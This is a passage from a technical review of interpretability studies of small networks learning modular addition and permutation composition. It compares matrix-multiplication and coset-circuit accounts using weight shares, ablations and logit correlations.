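Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, like the one in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, are a clear exception. They learn about n/2 frequencies, nearly all that exist. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, though they don't know why. They restrict their claim to networks with at least one of these additions.

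### Experiments across depth, architecture and modulus

McCracken and colleagues also tested whether neurons are simple. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers over a wide grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten random seeds for each setting. Then they replaced the pre-activations with fitted waves and checked whether the networks still had 100% accuracy.

The waves came in two forms. A first-degree wave is a wave in a plus a wave in b, as in a simple neuron. A second-degree wave contains products of waves in a and b, or equivalently a wave in a + b. In networks without attention, first-degree waves were enough in every layer, although later layers needed a sum of waves at several frequencies. In transformers, first-degree waves were enough only in the first layer, and later layers contained first-degree waves, second-degree waves and mixtures. For most settings,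 accuracy stayed at 100% after the replacement.

This is consistent with the product terms that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their neurons, because they fitted activations after ReLU, which creates product terms even when the pre-activation has none.

Some neurons don't fit the simple model. McCracken and colleagues describe "fine-tuning" neurons, which combine several multiples of one frequency and occurred in about a quarter of their runs modulo 91. In the network they examined closely, removing a whole group of these neurons hardly changed the accuracy. A few neurons in very wide networks had frequencies that were half a whole number. Overall, single waves fitted the neurons better as the layers became wider.

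The results for different moduli are harder to interpret. For n = 66, all architectures learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence that networks try to imitate the Chinese remainder theorem. But over 100,000 random seeds modulo 91, networks without attention learned every frequency about equally often, as they did modulo the prime 89. McCracken and colleagues say this result led them to the idea of approximate cosets. Neither result tests the theory if both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one count as support for it.

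### Comparing networks by shape

Some of the same researchers made a more specific claim about the clock and the pizza in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They studied four kinds of network that add modulo 59: transformers with fixed attention, transformers with trainable attention, and two kinds without attention. One of these last two adds the embeddings of a and b before the first hidden layer, and the other concatenates them, so that each input has its own weights.

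They grouped neurons by frequency and treated the pre-activations of each group as a cloud of points, with one point for each pair (a, b) and one coordinate for each neuron. If L and R have the same phase φ, a neuron's pre-activation is

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = (cos ωa + cos ωb) cos φ − (sin ωa + sin ωb) sin φ.

Every neuron in the group mixes the same two quantities, which are the coordinates of the pizza's average apart from a factor of 2, so the cloud is a flat disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons mix four quantities, cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb, and the cloud is a torus. Gromov's explicit weights have independent phases, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves that these weights also work with ReLU for any odd prime if the layer is wide enough.

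A clock would instead place the points on a circle according to a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that their theorem rules this out, but it does so only because it assumes simple neurons, whose pre-activations contain no wave in a + b. Whether trained networks meet that assumption is an empirical question.

One measurement used the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza. In a frequency group from each network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The published clock therefore had the same shape as the pizza before its first ReLU. A network with concatenated embeddings needed four components of about equal size, as expected for a torus.

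For a larger comparison, the researchers trained 703 networks of each kind, according to the paper's appendix, and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. After relabelling, a neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. Neurons in both kinds of transformer clustered near this line, while those in networks with concatenated embeddings were spread out. The researchers compared the distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions. The discrepancy was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.21 between either kind and the networks with concatenated embeddings.

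They also counted the holes in each cloud, which distinguish a disc (no holes) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two independent loops and an enclosed cavity). In 100 networks of each kind and depth, the first-layer clouds were mostly discs in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that add the embeddings, and tori in those that concatenate them. In later layers, the clouds moved towards a circle, which is the shape of the answers.

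Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that fixed and trainable attention lead to the same algorithm through equivalent shapes, and that the clock does not occur naturally. The evidence for similar shapes is good, but their own results don't support the stronger conclusion. When they recalculated the 2023 measures for many networks, the discrepancy between the two kinds of transformer was about 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.775 for gradient symmetricity. They describe the transformers as very close on all measures, but in their table they label the 0.775 discrepancy a "very strong difference". Gradient symmetricity is also the measure Zhong and colleagues used to rule out a clock.

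The paper's appendix suggests that the difference comes from trainable attention, which acts as a weak nonlinearity and gives some first-layer neurons a wave in a + b as well as the usual waves in a and b. This fits the modulo-113 transformer, where two attention heads produced products of waves in a and b. Networks with trainable attention therefore seem to use mostly the pizza algorithm, with some multiplication by attention.

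### What could refute the unification

Approximate cosets are defined too loosely to identify an algorithm. For a prime modulus, relabelling turns any single-frequency wave into one hump, and the inputs where a hump exceeds a threshold always form an arc. Any arc of three or more elements counts as an approximate coset. Scrambling the output weights of a trained network would leave its first-layer neurons active on the same approximate cosets, although the network could no longer add. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that all sinusoidal functions satisfy their theorem.

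The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also much weaker when n is prime. Modulo 91, knowing the remainder after division by 7 leaves 13 possible answers, so another remainder is necessary, but modulo 113, a single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, and further frequencies only increase its margin. The later proposal that all the networks implement a map from a torus to a circle has a similar weakness. Pairs of points on a circle form a torus and the answers form a circle, so this map is modular addition itself, which every correct network computes.

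McCracken and colleagues' best answer is that the theorem depends on neurons being simple, so they devoted most of the paper to testing that assumption. It could have failed, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the complete table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency. One neuron is far from a working network, but the result means that the task alone doesn't guarantee single frequencies.

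A network that needed first-layer neurons that mix unrelated frequencies, or that respond directly to a + b, would count against the unification. The replacement experiments tested for this by fitting first-degree waves to the first layer, which removes any wave in a + b that attention has supplied. Most transformers still answered every pair correctly. This is stronger evidence against a pure clock than the similarity of shapes, because it shows that these networks don't need multiplication by attention to get the right answer. The multiplication may still have an effect, since accuracy can stay at 100% while the right answer's lead over the others shrinks. Measuring the loss after the same replacement, as Nanda and colleagues did modulo 113, would show how much attention contributes.

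## Permutations of five objects, read as matrix multiplication

The clock algorithm for modular addition computes the cosine and sine of ω(a + b) from the cosines and sines of ωa and ωb. These cosines and sines are the entries of rotation matrices, and multiplying two rotation matrices produces the addition formulas. Chughtai and colleagues, who credit the core idea to Sam Marks, used this fact to extend the algorithm to every finite group, with irreps in place of rotations. They tested it mainly on the 120 permutations of five objects, partly because every finite group is a subgroup of some permutation group.

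### The algorithm

They call the algorithm "group composition via representations". For an irrep ρ of dimension d, it has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score is d, the trace of the identity matrix. No other candidate can score higher. Multiplying any element g of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is a complex number of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so it equals d only if they are all 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix. A wrong answer ties with the right one only if ρ assigns the identity matrix to abc⁻¹. This never happens with a faithful irrep, which assigns a different matrix to every element. The sign irrep is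 not faithful, and for permutations of five objects it gives the top score to the right answer and 59 wrong ones.

For addition modulo n, ρ(x) is a rotation by ωx, and the score is 2cos ω(a + b − c). This is the clock's score multiplied by 2. Using several frequencies means adding the scores of several irreps.

As in the clock, the input weights can supply ρ(a) and ρ(b) and the output weights can calculate the scores from ρ(ab), so only the multiplication needs the ReLU neurons. The evidence for the multiplication step matters most. *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, the workshop version of the paper, describes the method as "converting group composition to matrix multiplication".

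### Scores for five objects

Apart from the trivial irrep, the permutations of five objects have six irreps: the sign, the four-dimensional standard irrep, the "standard-sign" irrep (the standard matrices multiplied by the sign), two of dimension five and one of dimension six. The standard character is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The scores therefore depend only on how far c is from the right answer:

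| abc⁻¹ | Number of candidates | Standard | Sign | Standard plus sign | Standard-sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (c is right) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle of three | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

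The standard irrep picks out the right answer by itself, with a lead of 2 over the ten answers that differ from it by one swap. The sign cannot identify the answer alone, but adding it penalises those ten and increases the lead over the closest wrong answers to 3.

### Evidence from the logits

The network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in most detail has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They compared its 1.7 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, with each irrep's character at abc⁻¹. The correlation was 0.509 for the sign irrep, 0.767 for the standard irrep and zero for the other four. Since characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, the squared correlations can be added, so the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

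High accuracy alone would not produce this pattern. If a network gave the right answer one high logit and all other answers the same low one, its logits would correlate at only 0.09 with the sign character and 0.37 with the standard character, and more strongly with the characters of larger irreps. The loss on unseen pairs fell by 70% when the researchers kept only the two characters, so the network doesn't need the remaining 15% of the variance.

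The logits are good evidence that the network's output is close to the function the algorithm predicts. They don't show that the network multiplies matrices to compute it, because a network that had stored ρ(ab) for all 14,400 pairs would have the same logits.

### Evidence from the weights

The researchers then measured how much of the input and output weights belongs to each irrep:

| Irrep | L | R | U |
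|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 6.95% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| Standard | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| All others | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

The input weights use only 17 of a possible 120 independent functions of a: the 16 entries of the standard matrix and the sign. Removing the remaining 5.96% of the output weights lowered the loss by 12%, while keeping only that part raised it to 4.80, about the same as random guessing.

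These shares show that the weights lie in the space of two irreps. Each standard neuron's L(a) is a weighted sum of the 16 entries of ρ(a), so the neurons together may well hold the whole matrix, but this doesn't mean they use it as a matrix. In a 2024 course project, *replicating toy models of universality*, Reed repeated the logit and embedding measurements for addition modulo 113 and considered them sufficient to confirm the original paper's overall thesis, although neither measurement tests whether the network multiplies matrices.

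Each active neuron also uses only one irrep. Seven use the sign irrep and 119 the standard irrep, while the remaining two neurons are never active. The output weights follow the same grouping as the inputs, with 99.9% of the sign neurons' output weights in the sign irrep and 93.4% of the standard neurons' in the standard irrep. The totals for the whole network could not show this separation, because individual neurons could have mixed the two irreps, but the finding still covers only which irrep a neuron uses.

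### The sign neurons do multiply

The seven sign neurons are simple enough to read directly. Write s for the sign of a and t for the sign of b, each +1 or −1. Apart from a positive factor, each neuron computes one of four functions:

| s | t | ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(−s − t) | ReLU(s − t) | ReLU(−s + t) | First two minus last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
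| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The last column is always 2st, twice the sign of ab. (The paper's formula adds all four functions, which would give 2 for every input.) The minus signs come from the output weights, which are proportional to the sign of c for neurons of the first two types and to its negative for the others. Together, the neurons therefore raise the logits of all answers with the same sign as ab and lower the rest.

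This method requires at least four neurons, and other networks often had exactly four. In this network, a single neuron of the last type seems to serve two copies of the calculation.

This is direct evidence of multiplication, since every step from the input weights to the logits is visible. But the matrices are 1×1 and contain only 1 or −1. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the neurons essentially compute an exclusive-or, which checks whether two inputs differ, and that the method would not multiply arbitrary numbers.

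### The standard neurons

For the 119 standard neurons, the researchers measured how much of the variance in the activations comes from functions of a, b and ab in the neuron's own irrep:

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

Only 11.3% of the variance belongs to ρ(ab), the product that the algorithm needs. Chughtai and colleagues still hold that this is the part that matters, because removing the other parts didn't change the loss and removing ρ(ab) destroyed the network's performance. The sign neurons show how an output can depend only on the product even when most of the variance lies elsewhere. For them, ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st), so s, t and st each account for a third of the variance. The s and t terms cancel when the output weights combine the neurons, which leaves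 only st.

The main ablations gave these losses:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace the neurons' activations with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the sign of ab from the activations | 0.0009 |
| Remove the standard ρ(ab) from the activations | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign character from the logits | 0.0006 |
| Remove the standard character from the logits | 7.23 |
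| Remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

The small losses without the sign fit the table of scores, where the standard irrep still gives the right answer a lead of 2.

These experiments show that the answer depends on ρ(ab), but any network with similar logits would give the same result, however it computed them. Such a network's logits are weighted sums of its activations, and suitable weighted sums of the standard character over all c recover the entries of ρ(ab). So the activations must contain ρ(ab), and removing it must hurt performance. Replacing the activations with the entries of ρ(ab) can't test whether the network multiplies matrices either, because the replacement already contains the product, as it did in the modulo-113 transformer.

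Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard irrep. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because they first projected the activations onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab). The projected activations are combinations of those entries, so a suitable change of basis recovers the entries almost exactly as long as all 16 are present. The test did fail for irreps that the network had not learned. It shows that the whole product matrix is available in the hidden layer, but not how the network computes it.

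In the same change of basis, the scoring step, which maps ρ(ab) to the logits, had the sparse pattern of a trace. It paired each entry of ρ(ab) with the matching entry of ρ(c⁻¹) and weighted all pairs equally. This is specific evidence for the scoring step, since other maps within the same irrep would have looked different.

### How ReLU neurons might multiply larger matrices

For the standard irrep, the paper offers a suggestion instead of a worked-out circuit. In a suitable basis, most of the matrix entries are 0, 1 or −1. For two such numbers x and y, let p = x + y and q = x − y. Then

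xy = [ReLU(p − 1) + ReLU(−p − 1)] − [ReLU(q − 1) + ReLU(−q − 1)].

The formula is correct, but it doesn't fit this network well. It needs a constant of −1 inside each ReLU, whereas the network has no biases and its input weights have no constant part. It would also need more neurons than the network has. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices entry by entry takes 64 multiplications, or 256 neurons at four per multiplication, and the network has only 119 standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues expect networks to use something more efficient, such as Strassen's algorithm, but that still takes 49 multiplications, or 196 neurons. A network could use fewer, since it only has to handle 120 particular matrices, but the paper doesn't explain how.

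So the claim that the standard neurons multiply matrices rests on an analogy with the sign neurons and on the presence of the product. Stander and colleagues later challenged this inference with a different account of the same networks.

### Fifty-six more networks

Chughtai and colleagues developed the algorithm to test the universality hypothesis, which they divided into two versions. Under strong universality, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features (here, irreps) and circuits. Under weak universality, networks follow the same principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features.

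They trained both transformers and one-hidden-layer networks on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination of architecture and group. The groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects.

The pattern held for every group and architecture. In each case, a few irreps accounted for, on average, more than 93% of the input and output weights. ρ(ab) accounted for 8% to 17% of the activations, and removing it always increased the loss sharply. The researchers consider this evidence for weak universality. In a separate experiment on permutations of five objects, they varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons, and every network that generalised showed the same pattern.

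The characters explained 93% to 99% of the variance in the logits for the two cyclic groups, but only 25% to 85% for the noncommutative groups. They explained 85% for the main network. Of the four one-hidden-layer networks for permutations of five objects in this comparison, one also had 85%, and the others had 39%, 59% and 60%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to leftover terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) that the output weights cannot fully separate from ρ(ab), and they don't regard it as evidence against the algorithm.

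For permutations of five objects, keeping only ρ(ab) in the hidden layer lowered the loss in all eight networks, so the leftover terms did not help. For the cyclic groups, the same ablation increased the loss more than 300-fold in 14 of 16 networks, although only one of them ended up with a loss above 0.04. The paper's statement that this restriction doesn't affect performance is therefore too general.

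The comparison extends the evidence about irreps to many networks, but it adds little evidence about whether they multiply matrices. It uses the same shares and ablations as before, and a network that produced ρ(ab) in a different way could give the same results.

### Different irreps from seed to seed

Strong universality failed clearly. For permutations of five objects, the networks learned these irreps, listed in the order they appeared:

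| Seed | One hidden layer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sign, standard-sign, standard, one of dimension five | Sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | Sign, standard, the other of dimension five | Sign, standard |
| 4 | Sign, standard | Sign, standard |

The number of irreps that networks used varied too. For addition modulo 113, the networks with one hidden layer used 10 to 15 frequencies, and the transformers used three or four.

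A larger run with 50 seeds on permutations of five objects showed some regularity. Networks with one hidden layer most often learned the sign and standard irreps. They learned the standard-sign irrep and the two of dimension five less often, and never the one of dimension six. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn irreps of dimension four at most, and to show no preference between standard and standard-sign. The preference for the standard irrep surprised them, because standard-sign performs better for the same total weight. Standard-sign should perform better because on its own it gives the right answer a lead of 3 in the table of scores, compared with 2 for the standard irrep.

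The order in which networks learned the irreps was only partly predictable. They consistently learned the sign irrep first, even when they never generalised, and some small networks later dropped it, freeing capacity for a larger irrep. Dimension did not reliably predict the rest of the order. One network trained on even permutations learned a five-dimensional irrep before a three-dimensional one.

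Chughtai and colleagues conclude that studying one network is not enough to understand a task. In their main network, they found only two of the six possible circuits for permutations of five objects. They suggest that researchers could instead compile a "periodic table" of the features networks can learn.

### What theory predicts about the choice

Later theoretical work helps explain the variation, although it uses simpler networks. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for permutations of five objects, a network with a squared activation, at least 1,190 neurons and the largest possible margin uses all six non-trivial irreps, with each neuron using only one. A network with 128 ReLU neurons doesn't meet these conditions, so its use of two irreps doesn't contradict the theorem.

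He and colleagues found that the random starting weights determine which irrep a neuron learns. In their experiment on permutations of four objects, neurons more often learned irreps of higher dimension, although a low-dimensional irrep can ultimately reduce the loss more. This happens because a larger irrep has more matrix entries and so starts with a larger share of the random weights. The largest irrep never appeared in the 50 seeds, which seems to conflict with this result, but He and colleagues counted neurons trained with a squared activation on the complete table, without the factored weights and weight decay that may favour using few irreps.

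*Sequential Group Composition* instead addresses the order in which irreps are learned. For networks with polynomial activations and very small initial weights, it derives a score for each irrep, and the irrep with the highest score is learned next. With one-hot inputs and two elements to compose, a real irrep of dimension d scores 1/√d. The sign scores 1, the four-dimensional irreps 0.5 and the six-dimensional one 0.41, so lower dimensions should come first, but the larger irreps are nearly tied. The paper presents this as a form of strong universality and as the reason Chughtai and colleagues had trouble detecting the order. The bias toward lower dimensions should grow with the number of elements to compose. In an experiment on the six symmetries of a triangle, the delay between learning the sign and the two-dimensional irrep increased as the number of elements rose from two to five.

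## The same permutation networks, read as tests of coset membership

Stander and colleagues retrained the one-hidden-layer network that Chughtai and colleagues had analysed. They too found neurons that each used a single irrep, but they could not find the matrix multiplication. Their first clue was the histogram described earlier, which showed that one neuron's left input weights L were nearly constant on each coset of a 20-element subgroup.

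This subgroup, called F₂₀, consists of the permutations that send x to mx + k modulo 5, where the five objects are numbered 0 to 4, m is any of the four nonzero numbers, and k is any of the five. Apart from a constant, any function with one value per coset of F₂₀ lies in a single five-dimensional irrep, but most functions in that irrep are not constant on each coset. Knowing the neuron's irrep would therefore not have revealed the pattern.

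Nearly all the remaining neurons also took a small set of values that matched the cosets of some subgroup. Stander and colleagues concluded that the neurons test whether the product ab belongs to a particular coset, a mechanism they call a coset circuit.

### The sign neuron as a coset test

One of the four types of sign neuron computes ReLU(s − t), where s and t are the signs of a and b. It can also be read as a coset test, because s − t is zero exactly when ab belongs to the subgroup of even permutations. For odd products, s − t is 2 or −2, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. The product is therefore always odd when the neuron is active, but it is also odd a third of the time when the neuron is inactive. A second neuron that computes ReLU(t − s) detects the odd products that the first one misses. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

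Chughtai and colleagues described such neurons as multiplying 1×1 matrices. Stander and colleagues accept that description for the sign, but the two accounts differ over the larger irreps. The even permutations are a normal subgroup, so the cosets of a and b always determine the coset of ab. The only other subgroups of the permutations of five objects with this property are the one-element subgroup and the whole group.

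### A neuron that tests where one object goes

For other subgroups, the network combines a right coset of one subgroup with a left coset of a conjugate one. Stander and colleagues give the example of a neuron that uses the subgroup fixing object 1 for a and the subgroup fixing object 5 for b. L then depends only on which object a sends to place 1, and R only on where b sends object 5. The neuron's values are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for a, and −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for b. Adding them gives 25 possible sums:

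| | b sends 5 to 1 (R = −4) | 5 to 2 (−2) | 5 to 3 (0) | 5 to 4 (2) | 5 to 5 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a sends 1 to 1 (L = 4)** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **a sends 2 to 1 (2)** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **a sends 3 to 1 (0)** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **a sends 4 to 1 (−2)** | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **a sends 5 to 1 (−4)** | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose a sends object i to place 1, and b sends object 5 to place j. Then L(a) = 6 − 2i and R(b) = 2j − 6, so the sum is 2(j − i). It is zero exactly when i = j. Since b acts first, this is also exactly when ab sends 5 to 1: b moves object 5 to place j, and a moves whatever is there to place 1. (Stander and colleagues describe this coset as the permutations that send 1 to 5. Their worked products apply the left permutation first, which reverses the direction.)

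Any five different numbers would work for L, evenly spaced or not, as long as R has the same numbers with opposite signs in the matching places. When i and j differ, ab can be any of the 96 permutations that don't send 5 to 1, so the neuron can rule out one coset but can't identify which of the others contains ab.

As with the sign neuron, ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the neuron is active in only ten of the 20 cells with products outside the coset. It is inactive in the other ten and in the five cells with products in the coset. A second neuron with the values −L and −R is active in the ten cells outside the coset where the first is inactive. The two activations add up to |L(a) + R(b)|, which is zero only for products in the coset.

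### Twenty-five tests identify a permutation

Each of the 25 combinations of an object and a place has one such test. For any product ab, the five true statements of the form "ab sends object j to place i" describe the permutation completely. If ab reverses the order of the objects, for example, the true statements are that it sends 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 3, 4 to 2 and 5 to 1.

The output weights use these tests to eliminate wrong answers. When a neuron for "5 goes to 1" is active, it lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that send 5 to 1 and raises the other 96. The right answer never belongs to a coset that an active neuron rules out, while every wrong answer belongs to at least two. In an earlier version of the paper, Stander and colleagues found between 1 and 15 neurons for each test, with a median of around four. They plotted how four neurons for the same test affected the logits. With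 one neuron, the logits of permutations inside and outside the coset overlapped considerably, but with all four they hardly overlapped.

The same construction works for other families of conjugate subgroups. F₂₀ has six conjugates, including itself, which gives 36 tests for cosets of 20 permutations each.

### Scoring neurons by their cosets

The score that Stander and colleagues used to match neurons to subgroups measures how concentrated a function f is on the cosets of a subgroup H:

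C_H(f) = (sum over the cosets of H of the variance of f within the coset) / (variance of f over the whole group).

A score of 0 means that f is constant on every coset. For the histogram neuron and F₂₀, the score was 2.96 after 100,000 steps and less than 0.00001 after 130,000.

The formula adds the variances within the cosets instead of averaging them. F₂₀ has six cosets, so a score of 2.96 means that the average variance within a coset was about half of the total variance, and the cosets accounted for the other half. Stander and colleagues treat a score of 1 or more as a sign that the cosets don't help to explain the function, but that would only be true if the score were an average.

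Two subgroups have scores that don't depend on the function, as long as it isn't constant. The one-element subgroup always scores 0, because each of its cosets contains a single permutation and so has zero variance. The whole group always scores 1, because its only coset is itself. Stander and colleagues looked for the lowest score among the 156 subgroups. Their formula includes no exclusions, but they must have left out the one-element subgroup, since otherwise every neuron would have scored 0.

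The sum makes it unlikely that searching so many subgroups would produce good matches by chance. A function with random values scores about 2 for the even permutations, about 6 for F₂₀ and about 30 for a two-element subgroup, so its lowest score would normally be the automatic 1 for the whole group. In the training run that Stander and colleagues plotted, the median neuron's lowest score did start at about 1, and it fell close to zero as the network learned to generalise.

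A function that is constant on the cosets of H is also constant on the cosets of every subgroup of H, so an ideal neuron would score 0 for several subgroups. In a trained neuron with a little random noise, the largest of these subgroups usually has the lowest score, because its score sums over the fewest cosets.

A more serious limitation is that the measure is computed for L and R separately. A neuron could score almost 0 on both even if its values for a and b never cancelled in the right places, in which case it would test nothing about ab.

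### How many neurons pass, and what happens without the rest

Stander and colleagues applied the measure to 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. More than 99.2% of all neurons scored below 1. They report that the vast majority of these scored below 10⁻⁶, but "vast majority" is generous for the five-object networks. In the median network, 24 of the 128 neurons scored at least 10⁻⁵, and 42 scored at least 10⁻⁷.

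They then removed every neuron whose score was above a given threshold:

| Neurons removed | Accuracy of the 128 five-object networks |
|---|---|
| Score of 1 or more | Unchanged in 126 networks, 99% and 98% in the other two |
| Score above 10⁻⁵ | Still 100% at the median and the 25th percentile |
| Score above 10⁻⁶ | Lower at the 25th percentile |
| Score above 10⁻⁷ | Still 100% at the median, but many networks fail |

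The first row is a weak test because fewer than 1% of neurons, about one in each 128-neuron network, scored 1 or more. The stricter thresholds removed many more neurons, but most of these were still coset neurons, just slightly noisier. The results therefore mainly show that the networks have more neurons than they need.

In a harsher test, reported in the earlier version of the paper, Stander and colleagues kept only neurons with more than 90% of their weights in one irrep, and accuracy averaged 98.2% over 107 five-object runs. When they removed those neurons instead, accuracy was 8%. This shows that the networks' accuracy depends on the selected neurons, but because the neurons were selected by irrep and not by coset, the matrix-multiplication account predicts the same result.

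### Changing the network to test the mechanism

Because several theories can fit the same observations, Stander and colleagues also altered the networks in ways that should break a coset circuit or leave it intact. The results are averages over 128 networks for permutations of five objects:

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
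| Reverse the signs of both L and R | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the sign of R only | 0% | 22.36 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 |
| Add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |

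Swapping the embeddings of a and b was meant to refute the idea that both store the same information. A coset circuit needs right cosets for a and left cosets for b. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing (0.8%), but this is probably weak evidence about cosets. The two embeddings start from different random weights, and each half of the linear layer is trained on only one of them, so almost any network of this type would fail after the swap. If the swap had only exchanged L and R, the network would have computed ba, and its accuracy would have been 5.8%, because ba equals ab for 840 of the 14,400 pairs.

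The sign changes tested whether the information lies in L and R cancelling. If it does, reversing both should be harmless, because a sum of zero stays zero, while reversing only one should make performance much worse. The results match, but matrix multiplication predicts them too. Reversing both signs gives (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)) = ρ(ab), the correct product. Reversing one gives −ρ(ab), which turns the right answer's score from the highest into the lowest. That would explain why the loss is about 22, far worse than the 4.79 of random guessing.

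Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value to show that ReLU limits each neuron. A single neuron then tests coset membership perfectly and is active for every product outside the coset. The loss fell by a factor of about five million. They call this "a very strange property" that they would not expect from a network that multiplies matrices.

There is a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on cosets. Reversing both signs did not change the loss, which suggests that the x/2 parts of ReLU cancel across neurons, as they do in the idealised layer for modular addition. Only |x|/2 would then matter, so replacing ReLU with |x| would just double every logit. Suppose that ten wrong answers, such as those one swap away from the right one, share the original error equally. Doubling the logits would then reduce the loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to about 3.9 × 10⁻¹³, very close to the measured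 value. (The match may be partly luck, because the loss is an average over many inputs and networks.)

The formula that Chughtai and colleagues suggested for multiplying entries of 0, 1 and −1 behaves the same way. Replacing its four ReLUs with absolute values gives 2xy instead of xy. A network for addition modulo 23 also kept its perfect accuracy after this replacement, although a prime modulus has no useful cosets.

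The noise experiments tested whether zero is the threshold between "in the coset" and "not in the coset". If it is, pushing the pre-activations up should increase the loss more than pushing them down, because neurons that ought to be inactive would become active. Pushing them up produced about 14 times as much loss as pushing them down. This supports a threshold at zero, though any circuit that relies on many neurons staying inactive should show a similar asymmetry.

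### Counting shared cosets gives the same logits

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits coset circuits equally well. The clearest case is the correlation between the logits and the characters, which they explain by counting the cosets that contain both ab and a candidate c.

With the 25 tests, this count is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place. These correspond exactly to the objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place. The standard character of abc⁻¹ is that number minus 1, so

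number of shared cosets = standard character of abc⁻¹ + 1.

The right answer is in all five of the cosets that contain ab, an answer one swap away is in three of them, and every other answer is in fewer. If all 25 tests have equal weight, the logits from counting cosets differ from the logits from matrix multiplication only by a constant, so measuring the logits cannot distinguish the two algorithms.

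The proof by Stander and colleagues is more general but less exact. It applies to any subgroup whose coset-membership functions involve only the trivial irrep and one other. They show that the count then involves only those two irreps, and that its correlation with the character depends on how evenly the count uses the matrix entries. Among the permutations of five objects, the proof covers the even permutations, F₂₀ and the subgroups that fix one object. It doesn't cover smaller subgroups, such as the ten symmetries of a pentagon, whose membership functions involve several irreps.

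The concentration of the weights on a few irreps has a similar explanation. The worked neuron's L, like the membership test on S₃, belongs to the standard irrep, so its spectrum would contain only that irrep even though the network never uses ρ(a) as a matrix.

### The share of the product in the activations

ρ(ab) accounted for only a small part of the variance in the 2023 network's standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the variance they could not explain was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU.

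The worked coset neuron produces almost the same shares. Its activation has a variance of 5.44 over the 25 equally likely cells. It is 0 whenever ab sends 5 to 1, and averages 2 for every other product. That difference contributes a variance of 0.64, or 11.8% of the total. The averages along the rows and columns of the grid give the shares for a and b:

| Part of the activation | Worked coset neuron | Standard neurons in the 2023 network |
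|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| ρ(b) | 38.8% | 37.1% |
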